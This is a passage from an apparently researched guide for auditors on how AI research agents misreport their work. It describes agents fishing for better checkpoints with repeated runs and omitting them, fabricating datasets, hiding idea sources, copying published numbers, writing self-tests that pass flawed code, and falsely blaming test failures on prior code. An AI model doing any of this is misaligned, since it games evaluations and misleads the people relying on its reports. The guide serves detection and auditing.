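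To find out whether the test results affected the choice, Luo and colleagues proceeded as follows.

1. They let the systems carry out full projects and took five candidates from the logs of each project. They chose candidates that came in the same order on every measure, so that the one with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score, and so on down to the worst.
2. They gave the five candidates to the scoring step and recorded which one it picked.
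3. They reversed the test scores, so that the best-trained candidate now had the worst test score and the worst-trained candidate had the best. They left the training and validation scores alone and recorded the choice again.

Each system ran each of the 20 projects ten times under each condition, for 200 trials per condition. Reversing the test scores would have made no difference if the scoring step had relied only on training and validation scores.

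| Candidate, ranked by training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, original test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original test scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

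The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst-trained candidate when that candidate also had the worst test score, but picked it about half the time when it had the best test score. Agent Laboratory reacted less strongly to test scores. It still picked the best-trained candidate most often, more than 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice.

The 200 trials are ten repeats of the same 20 projects, so they are not independent, and the tiny p-values that Luo and colleagues report overstate the certainty. Even so, a fall from 82% to 31.5% is hard to explain by chance. The practical effect is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because candidates that do well in validation usually do well on the test too. In ordinary use, the scoring step would often pick the same candidate with or without the test scores. The reported score would still be too high, because the system would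 be reporting the best of several test results as if it were the only one. An auditor can check the code for this flaw by looking at what the selection step takes as input.

A different experiment, meant to catch systems that train on the test data, revealed the partial and artificial datasets that some of the papers failed to disclose. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set, so that even a classifier that applied the rule perfectly would score only 80% or 70%. A clearly higher score would suggest that the classifier had learned the flipped labels. Each system did 20 runs, and neither was caught training on test data. However, some scores were above the maximum for another reason.

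In one run, Agent Laboratory reported 71% where the maximum was 70%. Its code used only part of the benchmark. On a random sample of 1,000 examples, the share of flipped labels varies by about 1.4 percentage points, so 71% would not be unusual. Luo and colleagues found that in five of its 20 runs, the AI Scientist v2 had sampled from the supplied data or made up its own data. It reported 80.3% and twice 100% where the maximum was 80%, and 97.5% and 100% where the maximum was 70%.

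These five scores were suspicious because the researchers knew the maximum, which an auditor of a real benchmark rarely does. Even knowing the maximum is not always enough. In another run, Agent Laboratory made up a dataset and reported 66%, which was below the 70% limit, so the substitution was visible only in the code and logs.

### What newer agents left out

Both systems date from 2025, and The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, a long-superseded OpenAI model. Newer agents are much more capable, but their reports can still differ from the work they did. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test in which nine frontier agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to existing science papers. Scientists at US national laboratories supplied the research directions and the conditions that a good paper must meet. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the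 agent claimed work it never did or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

The failure rate depends partly on which AI judge grades the papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of them with a different AI judge, twice as many passed. In their hand-checked sample, about four in five unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but came from a different run, metric or experiment than the paper said. A list of runs is useful because an auditor who only checks that a number appears somewhere in the files would miss most of these errors.

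InnovationEval is a clearer example of runs being left out on the way to a better score. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were each asked to beat a strong existing method with 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. According to Owen and Bye, the human technique the agents had to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which further trains a language model by having it learn from its own earlier mistakes.

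Neither agent came close to matching SDPO, and both fell back on the near-identical runs described earlier. They submitted their best result for each dataset, which gives an agent another chance to benefit from luck on every dataset. Because those results may come from different runs, the submitted scores can be better as a set than those of any single run. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the metrics, while Sol didn't mention its repeats at all.

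When Owen and Bye excluded the gains that came from these repeats, nothing remained of Fable 5's claimed improvement, which was noise. Sol's method had a small real effect, apparently copied from earlier methods that Sol had access to. On a generous assessment, the method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also slowed training, and when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of training time, the part of the method that fell within the task achieved 15%. The fall from 35% to 15% therefore doesn't measure selection alone.

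This evidence comes from one task and two models, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. It does show that a large computing budget doesn't protect against selection, and may make it easier, because the agent can run more repeats. Sorting the runs by their settings would have quickly revealed groups of nearly identical runs, with only the best of each group in the submission.

The write-ups also left out where ideas came from. GPT-6 Astra, a later model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its write-up never mentioned SDPO, although the model had searched the starting code for that name.

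### Whether agents do this knowingly

Selective reporting misleads readers whether or not it is deliberate, but intent affects what the auditor should expect from the rest of the evidence. An agent that omitted runs through carelessness will probably have left complete logs and may report everything if asked. An agent that is trying to hide runs might also delete saved models or write a misleading log.

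The transcripts from InnovationEval are the most direct evidence of awareness. Owen and Bye say the transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeats would falsely inflate their scores and went ahead anyway. They call this likely reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, but they leave open whether it was intentional cheating, genuine confusion or incoherent behaviour.

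An agent can lose access to information before it writes its report. Long projects produce more text than a model can take in at once, so earlier material gets summarised or lost. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a software fault forced the agent's session to restart 14 times in one project and five times in the other, and the agent lost some of its context each time. An agent could then omit an early run without intending to hide it. This explanation fits Fable 5 poorly, because its write-up mentioned the repeats, but only for some metrics.

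Other studies have tested what agents do when asked to look for a particular result. In the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues, one prompt told the agents to try alternative defensible methods and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. With this instruction, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 2 of 20 normally. Codex's count rose only from 3 to 5.

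Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its conclusions. The share of its statistical models that showed a significant negative effect, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 19% to 26%, a difference well within the margin of error. The main change was in how it drew conclusions from the estimates. Under the normal prompt, 11 of its 20 plans set an explicit rule for what would count as support, such as at least four of six outcomes being negative and significant, and ten of its conclusions quoted a rule set in advance. Under the new prompt, eight plans set a rule and only two conclusions quoted one. In one attempt, Claude Code acknowledged that the conclusion depended on which summary it used, then chose a looser rule over the test its main analysis called for.

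An auditor with a complete list of these models could still have missed the selection, because it happened after all the models had run. To find it, the auditor has to compare the decision rule in the plan with the one in the conclusion. The auditor should also read the prompt, since a person may have asked for the selection. Claude Code was following instructions in this experiment, so the result is better evidence of its obedience than of what it would do unasked.

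A stated belief had less effect than an instruction. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents that they were social scientists who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, the average estimates hardly moved. Verdicts of support rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance. This seems to conflict with the drift that Miao and colleagues found when they planted beliefs in agents studying almost the same question, but the designs of the two experiments may explain the difference. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents revised their analyses round after round and then chose one model to report, which gave a belief many chances to influence the result. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the models that an agent fitted, so a biased choice at the end could have affected only the verdict.

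Agents can also drift towards an expected answer without being asked. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave Claude Code and Codex the data and code behind 54 published papers and asked them to reproduce 221 results. For ten of these, some of the data or code was missing, and the right answer was that the result could not be reproduced. Both agents got all ten right in each of three rounds. When the agents also had the published paper, correct answers on these ten fell to 63% for Claude Code (about 11 wrong answers out of 30) and 90% for Codex, because the agents tended to copy the published number instead of reporting a failure. Subtle changes to the prompt could also push the agents to search for an analysis that confirmed the published finding. An auditor who checks each reported number against the list of runs would catch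 a copied number, because no run produced it.

In the A/B-testing report described earlier, the selection happened openly. The staff the agent was working for had in effect asked it to search for a significant week, and it told them it recommended dropping unfavourable days. A later reader who saw the remaining days and didn't know there were others would be misled.

### Agents that gave up their more marketable claims

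The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. It uses a method the investigators call shadow evaluation, in which an agent works on the central question of a good but unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade what it produces. Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each had six days and $3,000 in model calls, plus computing time for experiments. According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of the investigators, the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs.

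One agent studied whether the personalities that language models adopt can be controlled. It had planned to lead with a positive finding, but dropped it after an early test showed no effect. A later comparison with a rival method, under an equal training budget, overturned the paper's main claim. On the last day the agent spent nine hours testing a new method, which failed, and it logged that failure too. The other agent was looking for a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model was built for. When a repeat on a second model seemed to reverse its negative result, which would have made the paper more exciting, it checked the statistics and found an error.

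The investigators found that neither agent had hidden or misrepresented its work, which most of their collaborators had not predicted. Of 11 collaborators who answered a survey before seeing any results, seven expected the agents to cherry-pick or p-hack, and four expected them to misreport or lie about the success of an experiment.

Each project had a lead agent, called the orchestrator, that handed out work to other agents, called subagents. Subagents did invent or misrepresent results on five occasions, but the orchestrator caught all five, and none reached the final papers. The investigators had specifically told the orchestrator to double-check the subagents' work, so this is good evidence that checking helps, but weaker evidence about what would happen without that instruction.

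Caution is also warranted because the main evidence comes from two projects whose agents knew that someone would grade their papers as conference submissions. The finding also covers only hidden or misrepresented work. An agent can report every run and still weaken the result by how it chooses what to test. David Africa, one of the expert reviewers, wrote that the results of the personality study "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", and criticised its personality traits as seemingly hand-picked. The agent's own AI reviewer made the same complaint and called the chosen traits "the friendliest possible case". Some collaborators also thought that settling early on a negative result resembled reward hacking, since the task required a paper and a negative paper was a way to finish it.

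InnovationEval gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score to beat, and the model left its repeated runs out of the write-up. A follow-up to the shadow evaluations repeated the project on detecting changed data, which allowed a negative answer. The same model registered its hypotheses in advance for that project and reported a negative finding. Two cases can't prove that the different goals caused the different reporting, but they give an auditor more reason to count the runs when an agent had a numerical target.

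## Checking the choice of benchmarks and metrics

A complete list of runs shows what the agent did, but not which benchmarks it avoided, so the auditor also needs a list of the benchmarks the agent could have used.

Which benchmarks belong on the list depends on the claim. In the invented case, all 20 benchmarks the company supplied belong on it if the report claims a better classifier overall, but perhaps three do if it claims only better handling of German billing messages. When nobody has supplied a set, the auditor has to build one from outside sources. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models by taking the benchmarks in the main results tables of five developers' release reports and keeping those that at least two of the reports cite. This method will miss a benchmark that most developers avoid, so the auditor should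 add any missing benchmarks that the system's users would care about.

For each benchmark on the list, the auditor then finds out from the run log when the agent chose it and what the agent knew by then. Suppose the log for the invented case gives this picture:

| Benchmarks | When the agent chose them | Scores it had seen | New classifier | In the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | In its plan | None | Better | Yes |
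| D, E | In its plan | None | Worse | No |
| F | After the first results | A to E | Better | Yes |
| G, H | After the first results | A to E | Worse | No |
| The other twelve | Never | None | Unknown | No |

The agent's claim of "better on all four benchmarks" is true of A, B, C and F, but the agent tried eight benchmarks and improved only on those four. A change with no real benefit would also improve on four out of eight on average. The correction for selecting four results should count only the eight benchmarks the agent tried, because it couldn't select on scores it never saw.

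The switch from D and E to F is the most suspicious entry because it followed a bad result. The log may contain a reason, such as that the messages in D and E are five years old. The auditor can check that reason against the benchmarks the agent kept. If A is just as old, age doesn't explain the switch.

Choosing benchmarks before training doesn't rule out biased selection, because an agent that has seen other systems' scores can guess which benchmarks are easy.

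### Which benchmarks two AI research systems chose

Luo and colleagues tested for this in the study in which they reversed the test scores. They made 20 datasets for their symbol-sequence task and arranged them in strict order of difficulty. Each was harder than the one before in one way, with a more complicated hidden rule, more kinds of symbol or longer sequences. All the datasets had the same size and balance of labels. The researchers named each one with a random five-letter code and changed the order of the list for every run, so neither the name nor the position revealed the difficulty.

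The two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, had to choose four of the 20 datasets for evaluating their method. In one condition, the prompt also gave a best score so far for each dataset. The researchers had set these scores and given easier datasets higher ones. The other condition's prompt omitted the scores. Each system made 1,000 attempts in each condition.

When Agent Laboratory could see the scores, it took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the 945 attempts in which it chose datasets. When it couldn't, it took the same four in 79.6% of 927 such attempts. A random draw would produce those four once in 4,845 times.

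The AI Scientist v2 behaved differently. Its choices fell into the five levels of difficulty as follows:

| Best scores in the prompt? | Easy | Moderate | Standard | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 18.0% | 17.9% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| Yes | 47.1% | 16.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 15.9% |

The AI system chose about evenly without the scores, but nearly half of its choices were easy datasets when it had them. These figures cover only the research plans that named any datasets (308 of 1,000 without the scores and 350 with them), although the prompt called for datasets in every plan.

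### Cherry-picking or a habit

Agent Laboratory seems to have chosen the first four datasets out of habit. The list was in random order, so those four were no easier than the rest, and the system gained nothing by choosing them. The same habit could do damage at a company that lists its 20 benchmarks from the oldest messages to the newest, because the agent would test its classifier only on the oldest. An auditor can spot this by comparing the agent's choice with the list it received, or by shuffling the list and asking the agent to choose again.

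The AI Scientist v2 is harder to judge. It must have used the best scores, since it preferred easy datasets only when it could see those scores. However, it had been prompted to justify its choice by how the benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths", which is close to an invitation to choose favourable ones. It also chose the benchmarks before training anything, so it had no results of its own to pick from.

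Choosing easy datasets isn't an especially good way for the system to cherry-pick. The task was to improve on the best existing scores, which were highest on the easy datasets, so the hard ones left more room for a large improvement. Easy datasets do raise the accuracy reported in the paper, but they don't make a strong earlier result easier to beat. The system may have taken high scores as a sign of a well-established benchmark, or copied a habit from the papers it had learned from. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

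The experiment also can't show whether either system would have swapped a benchmark after a bad result, because Luo and colleagues stopped the attempts before training began. In a pilot study, Agent Laboratory kept its first choice through the later stages. Auditors should compare the new system's accuracy with earlier scores on the same benchmark. An accuracy of 96% is unimpressive if the previous best was 97%.

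Newer agents still choose data badly, sometimes in ways that don't visibly benefit them. One example is the hand-picked personality traits in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The expert reviewers found major problems with the choice of data in both projects, which the investigators attributed to poor judgment about what good research requires.

### Which metrics the systems reported

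A metric needs the same questions as a benchmark. Luo and colleagues gave both systems two new metrics for the symbol task, each a weighted form of accuracy. Shape-weighted accuracy is

SWA = (sum of shape counts over the sequences classified correctly) / (sum of shape counts over all sequences)

where the shape count is the number of different shapes in a sequence. A sequence with four shapes therefore counts four times as much as a sequence with one. Colour-weighted accuracy (CWA) does the same with colours. Neither is a better measure of success than the other, so a system has no principled reason to report only one.

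The researchers then made the two metrics give different results. In half of the runs, they mislabelled 30% of the test sequences with all four shapes, which lowered SWA more than CWA. In the other half, they mislabelled 30% of those with all four colours, which lowered CWA more. A simple classifier scored 68.0% on SWA and 71.5% on CWA in the first case, and 66.6% and 61.6% in the second. A system that chose the metric with the higher score would report CWA in the first case and SWA in the second. The researchers also varied which metric came first in the prompt, and ran each combination ten times.

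When SWA came first, Agent Laboratory reported only SWA in all 20 runs, whether it was the better number or the worse one. The system's records show that it chose the metric in these runs while planning, before it had any results. When CWA came first, it reported both metrics in 17 runs and only SWA in three. Those three were among the ten runs where SWA was the better number, and there were none among the ten where it was worse, but this difference could easily be chance.

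The AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of its 40 runs and only SWA in two, where SWA was the less favorable metric. In the other 16, it replaced both with measures such as the F1 score (a common alternative to accuracy), the training loss (the error on the training data) or a metric of its own. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse. The substitutions still matter, because training loss can't show how well a classifier handles new data.

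The experiment had only ten runs per combination, so it could have missed a weak preference for flattering metrics. An auditor with the saved predictions can check the reported metric directly, by calculating every metric that fits the claim and seeing whether the reported one makes the result look unusually good. Each extra metric takes seconds to compute and requires no new training.

A change of metric can also be legitimate. Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, describes one in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. On 30 September 2026 it changed its "steerability" score for agents. The old version measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. The new version judges every turn of the conversation. The company acknowledges that the change favours the newest models, but it dated the change, gave the reason,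 applied it to all models and promised to publish past scores under the new definition. An agent that switches metrics overnight can document the switch in the same way, with two sentences and a table.

### How far the choice of data can move a ranking

In the calculation for picking four benchmarks from 20, all the differences were assumed to be luck. Real systems also have strengths and weaknesses, which a cherry-picker can also exploit. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much this adds by running 13 forecasting models on varied public datasets and searching for the selection of datasets that made each model look best.

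Choosing four datasets, a typical number for papers in the field, could make six of the 13 models (46%) appear to be the best and ten (77%) appear to be in the top three. With three datasets, about 54% could appear to be the best and 92% in the top three. With six, 77% could still reach the top three. One model, Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet a paper could have presented it as the best on five datasets.

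These percentages are upper limits, since they show what a determined cherry-picker could do, not how often anyone does it. Roque and colleagues also count the random choice of a few unrepresentative datasets as cherry-picking, so an honest agent can produce the same misleading table by accident. Few fields have a fixed set of datasets that would prevent this. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (2026) looked at 28 studies of methods for choosing which variables a model should use. The studies used 2 to 19 datasets each, and only four studies included a particularly complex set of cancer data.

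*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) shows how the choice of datasets can make an idea with no merit look good. The archive then held 85 datasets of time series, which are measurements ordered in time, such as heartbeats. The standard simple classifier gives a new series the class of the known series closest to it, point by point. The archive's maintainers invented a rival method, FQT, and wrote a mock report on it. FQT beat the standard method on all 20 datasets in the report, with the same data splits and the same classifier, and the reported results were all accurate. If those 20 datasets were a fair sample and the two methods were equally good, FQT would win on all 20 about once in a million times.

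FQT, or "First Quarter Truncation", throws away the first 25% of every series and then applies the standard method. Across all 85 datasets, it beat the standard method on 19 and lost or drew on 66, counting a win as an error at least one percentage point lower. (The mock report's twentieth win was smaller than that.) The losses were generally larger than the wins, and on one medical dataset accuracy fell by 23 points. The wins were real, since the start of a series sometimes contains little useful information, so re-running the 20 reported comparisons would have confirmed them all.

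For several years the maintainers tried to prevent this by asking users to informally pledge to test on every dataset. Some users still tested on only a few, and the maintainers suspect that some of them avoided citing the archive so as not to draw attention to what they had done.

Even with a complete set of data, an evaluator has choices to make. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) compared their company's own forecasting method with alternatives. They kept the data and the forecasting methods fixed and changed only decisions that an evaluator makes. The company is a marketplace for technical services, and the data were its monthly sales to 1,887 business customers.

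The company's method came second of 19 on total sales, and no other method was significantly better. On sales to individual customers, it came 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. To rule out other explanations, Islam and Mohammed repeated the comparison with the same 19 methods and the same dates. The company's method still came second on the total but 17th on individual customers. This happened because the ups and downs of separate customers largely cancel out in the total, leaving a smooth line that almost any method can predict. Islam and Mohammed found the same reversal in public sales data from Walmart, where a method of the same type came first of seven on the total and last on individual products.

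The choice of what to score also affected how the methods ranked. Some users need a range within which sales will probably fall, as well as a single figure. The ranking by single figures had a correlation of only 0.39 with the ranking by ranges. For customers with irregular orders, the correlation was 0.02, or practically no relation.

Both rankings in each of these pairs are valid, since a finance department may care about the total and a sales team about each customer. The same issue arises with the message classifier. Accuracy over all messages mostly reflects the largest product lines, while an average over benchmarks gives a small language the same weight as a large one. If the agent doesn't report which it used, or if the log shows that it calculated both before choosing one, the auditor should ask for both figures.

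### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Companies make similar selections, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* documents the best-known case. Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and then Arena, let developers test unreleased models under anonymous names and see the scores privately. Only the models they released got public scores. The study found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images.

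The researchers tried the method themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in the outcome, as did the operator.

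Arena replied that the two identical copies' scores agreed within their margins of error. They did, since each margin was about 20 points, but a developer who published only the higher score would still have moved past four rivals by luck. Arena also denied having a secret policy, pointing to rules it had published in March 2024, and said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed.

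The two sides disagreed most about the size of the gain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena said these figures depend entirely on how much the simulated models differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size. The best of 50 equal models scores about 2.25 standard errors above the average, so 11 points corresponds to a standard error of about five.

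*Feedback on Figure 7*, the operator's technical note on the simulation, explains the disagreement. A developer who tests many variants may find one that is better or one that scored well by luck. The operator argues that benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find the better one, and that luck affects the score less as new users vote. The operator has the stronger case on luck, because new votes, like a held-out test for a classifier, provide data that wasn't used to choose the variant.

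Collecting new votes can't correct for a model that is better at winning votes than at other tasks. In April 2025 Arena said that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was one that Meta had customised "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the statement on his blog. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment in which raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70% raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, and so can't represent votes by people. This limits what the experiment can show about the leaderboard, but it doesn't answer the general concern about models tuned to a single test.

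Willison objected to the operator's first response for a different reason. If developers can withdraw the scores of dozens of variants, readers lose information about how reliably each company builds good models, and collecting more votes on the published variant doesn't restore it.

Since then the operator has changed how it labels scores more than what it lets developers do. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. In September 2025 it extended this to every model it had tested anonymously before release, using the label "preliminary". Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of April 2026, keeps the label. A developer that offers a model on the site before its full release must now confirm in writing that the released model will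 be identical.

The same policy still lets a developer test several private variants, and only the developer receives their results. It adopts neither of the study's two main recommendations, which were to publish every score permanently and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time. Readers can now see that a new score may still change, but they can't see how many other variants the developer tried.

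Leaderboards at least apply the same test to every model, whereas developers choose the tests they report in their own announcements. *GardenBench* (2026) points out that they can publish the benchmarks on which a model does well and leave out the others. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) notes that most scores for leading models come from the companies themselves, and that independent checks follow weeks or months later.

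### Good reasons for using few benchmarks

Most evaluations use a subset of the available benchmarks, often for good reasons such as limited resources. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) used 22 of the 75 competitions in MLE-bench and 10 of the 40 problems in ALE-Bench. Both are "lite" sets that the benchmarks' creators recommend, so the people running the evaluation did not choose the tasks themselves. The creators of MLE-bench offer their lite set for cases where the full set takes too many resources.

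An auditor can use running times to check a claim that more benchmarks would have taken too long. In the invented case, training takes hours but scoring a finished classifier on 1,000 messages takes seconds, so running time can't explain why the report leaves out 16 benchmarks. Dau and colleagues praise a paper that explained that it used 17 small datasets because its algorithm was slow, but they reject the common excuse that there was no space for more results, since a single chart can show any number of them.

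An agent can fairly leave out benchmarks as irrelevant if it limits its claim to match. For example, an agent that made a classifier handle German messages better can leave out the French benchmarks, but its report should then say "better on German messages". If it claims the classifier is better overall, the auditor should treat the French benchmarks as missing.

The hardest reason to judge for omitting a benchmark is saturation, which means that the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models report no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Several leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU. The Indian models have their strongest results on these two benchmarks. Omitting the benchmarks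 is therefore convenient for the leading models' developers, as reporting them is for the Indian developers. The paper warns that a developer may also omit a benchmark for strategic or cost reasons.

The auditor can at least check whether a benchmark is saturated by looking at the old system's score. A classifier that already scores 99% can't improve by more than one percentage point. But it can still get much worse, so saturation justifies leaving a benchmark out of the main comparison but not out of the search for regressions.

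For any of these reasons, the auditor can ask:

- Did the agent write the reason down before it saw the scores?
- Does the reason apply to any benchmark that it kept?
- Would another person, given only the reason, have chosen roughly the same set?
- Did the agent narrow its claim to match what it tested?

An agent may fail the first question because it kept poor records. Failing the second is more serious, because it means the agent based its choice on something other than its stated reason.

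### When a low score is convenient

Sometimes the agent benefits from a low score, most simply when the score belongs to the system it has to beat. If the agent looks up the old classifier's results on all 20 benchmarks and picks the four where it did worst, those low scores will be partly due to bad luck. A new classifier that is no better will then seem to improve, even though the agent chose the benchmarks before training it. If the old classifier's true accuracy is 80% on every benchmark and each benchmark has 1,000 messages, its four lowest scores will be about 1.7 points too low on average. The false improvement can be that large, but it is smaller if both classifiers tend to fail on the same messages. An auditor who looks only for choices made after the new results would miss this.

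AI companies can also benefit from a low score. They test whether their models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and a high score may oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release. Selective reporting can lower a score as much as it can raise one, since the lowest of 20 equivalent runs is as far below the average as the highest is above it.

Evaluators can also get a low score by making little effort to bring out a model's full ability. Researchers call this effort elicitation, and it includes the choice of prompts, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts. A model that solves a task in 10% of single attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 65% of the time. A report could give either figure, but the second is closer to what a persistent user could achieve. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*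 (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological benchmarks with a reporting checklist called STREAM. Many reports gave basic information about elicitation, but often not enough for a reader to judge whether the score was close to the model's true ability.

The auditor therefore has to reverse the usual questions and look for missing runs with high scores, benchmarks that the evaluators dropped after a strong result, and tools that the model would have in real use but lacked in the test. It also makes sense here to ask for the score under the best prompt and settings, because someone trying to misuse the model can search for them too. That best score is partly luck, which the evaluators can remove by repeating the winning set-up on new tasks.

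*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* also recommends that developers publish in advance what kind of results would indicate a substantially higher risk than they expect. Otherwise, a company can explain away each worrying score, just as an agent can find a reason to drop each benchmark it did badly on.

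## Checking tests that the system wrote for itself

Agents also write tests, often for code they have just written. Suppose the agent in the invented case also wrote a program that sends each classified message to the right team, wrote 40 new tests for it, and included those 40 in "tests pass". This is a form of selective testing, because the agent decided what would count as a failure before any test ran. An auditor can find the 16 benchmarks that an agent left out when it reported four of 20, but there is no record of a test that nobody wrote.

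The agent's tests can also pass because it misunderstood a requirement and made the same mistake in both the code and the test. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which GPT-5.5 had to build a customer-service agent for a bank. GPT-5.5 assumed that this agent couldn't look up customers by name or email address, although the bank's system had tools for both. One of its five test scenarios therefore rewarded the agent for asking for a customer number. GPT-5.5 then coded the agent to refuse names and email addresses, and the agent's score on GPT-5.5's tests rose from 0.785 to 1.0. On the benchmark's hidden tests, the finished agent succeeded in 5 of 97 cases. The wrong assumption can't explain all of those failures, because the task is hard. Two human builders, who could use an AI assistant, scored 9% and 21%.

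### Self-grades and held-out scores

AppSci-Bench has seven tasks of this kind, from handling airline bookings to checking invoices. The model under test, here called the builder, interviews a simulated client who reveals the details only when asked. It then builds an agent for the client, writes its own test cases and scoring rules, and uses them to improve the agent. When the builder submits the agent, the benchmark shuts the builder down and scores the agent on cases the builder never had.

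Seven models made three attempts at each task, and 132 of the resulting builds had a recorded score on the builder's own tests. That score reached 0.99 or more in 86 builds (65%). This took 2.5 rounds of testing on average, and 26 builds did so in the first round, before the builder had tried to improve anything. The median number of test cases per build was only 7.5.

A high self-grade did not mean that the agent was good. GPT-5.5 reached a self-grade of 0.99 in 18 of its 21 builds, the highest share of any model, but its agents averaged 24% on the held-out cases. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.99 in 15 of 21 builds, and its agents averaged 58%.

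Srivastava and colleagues also scored the intermediate versions of Claude Opus 4.8's builds on the held-out cases. From the first version to the last, the builder's self-grade rose by an average of 16.9 points per build, and the held-out score rose by 3.2. The two scores come from different cases and scoring rules, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of exaggeration. The invoice task is a clearer example, because its self-grade rose by 54.9 points while its held-out score didn't change.

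The self-grades were better at showing the direction of change. Both scores changed in 11 of the 24 improvement steps, and in ten of those they moved in the same direction. In another six steps the self-grade rose but the held-out score didn't change, so the builder kept a change with no measurable benefit. This comparison covers only 13 of the 21 builds, because in the other eight the self-grade had reached its maximum at the first step. Those eight builds had the least informative tests, so the self-grades would probably look worse if they were included.

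### How much a passing self-test predicts

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten coding agents on 73 tasks taken from the histories of real software projects. In each task the agent builds one feature in 2 to 10 stages, and each stage extends the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests check the new behaviour after every stage, but the agent never learns the result.

The agents' own tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, compared with 45.2% of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests failing and 50.4% of all stages. By these figures, the agent's own tests were passing at the end of about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests and about 70% of the stages that failed the hidden tests.

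| | Passed hidden tests, all such stages | Passed hidden tests when the agent's own tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Previous stage was correct | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Previous stage had failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

After a failed stage, three out of four passing self-tests were therefore misleading. In both rows of the table, a passing self-test raises the chance of success by only one or two percentage points, which suggests that the tests had not become worse. Stages built on broken code usually fail, so an auditor learns far more from knowing whether the previous stage worked. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agents did not detect the earlier error, and their new tests seldom went back to earlier stages.

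Using a stronger agent doesn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 did best overall, but its stages passed the hidden tests about as often when its own tests failed (68.1%) as when they passed (68.6%).

Wang checked a random sample of 60 stages and found that the agent could have known what the hidden tests required in all of them. In each stage, the agent had tested every stated criterion and its tests had passed, but the hidden tests had failed. In 34 stages, the specification explicitly stated the behaviour that the agent got wrong. In 12 it followed from the specification, and in 14 from the code the agent had started with.

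The agents' own tests failed in 367 stages. In 321 of these, the agents said that the failure was unrelated to their work or existed before it, but they had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321. An auditor can run that check quickly if the starting code is still available.

### Tests that leave out the connections

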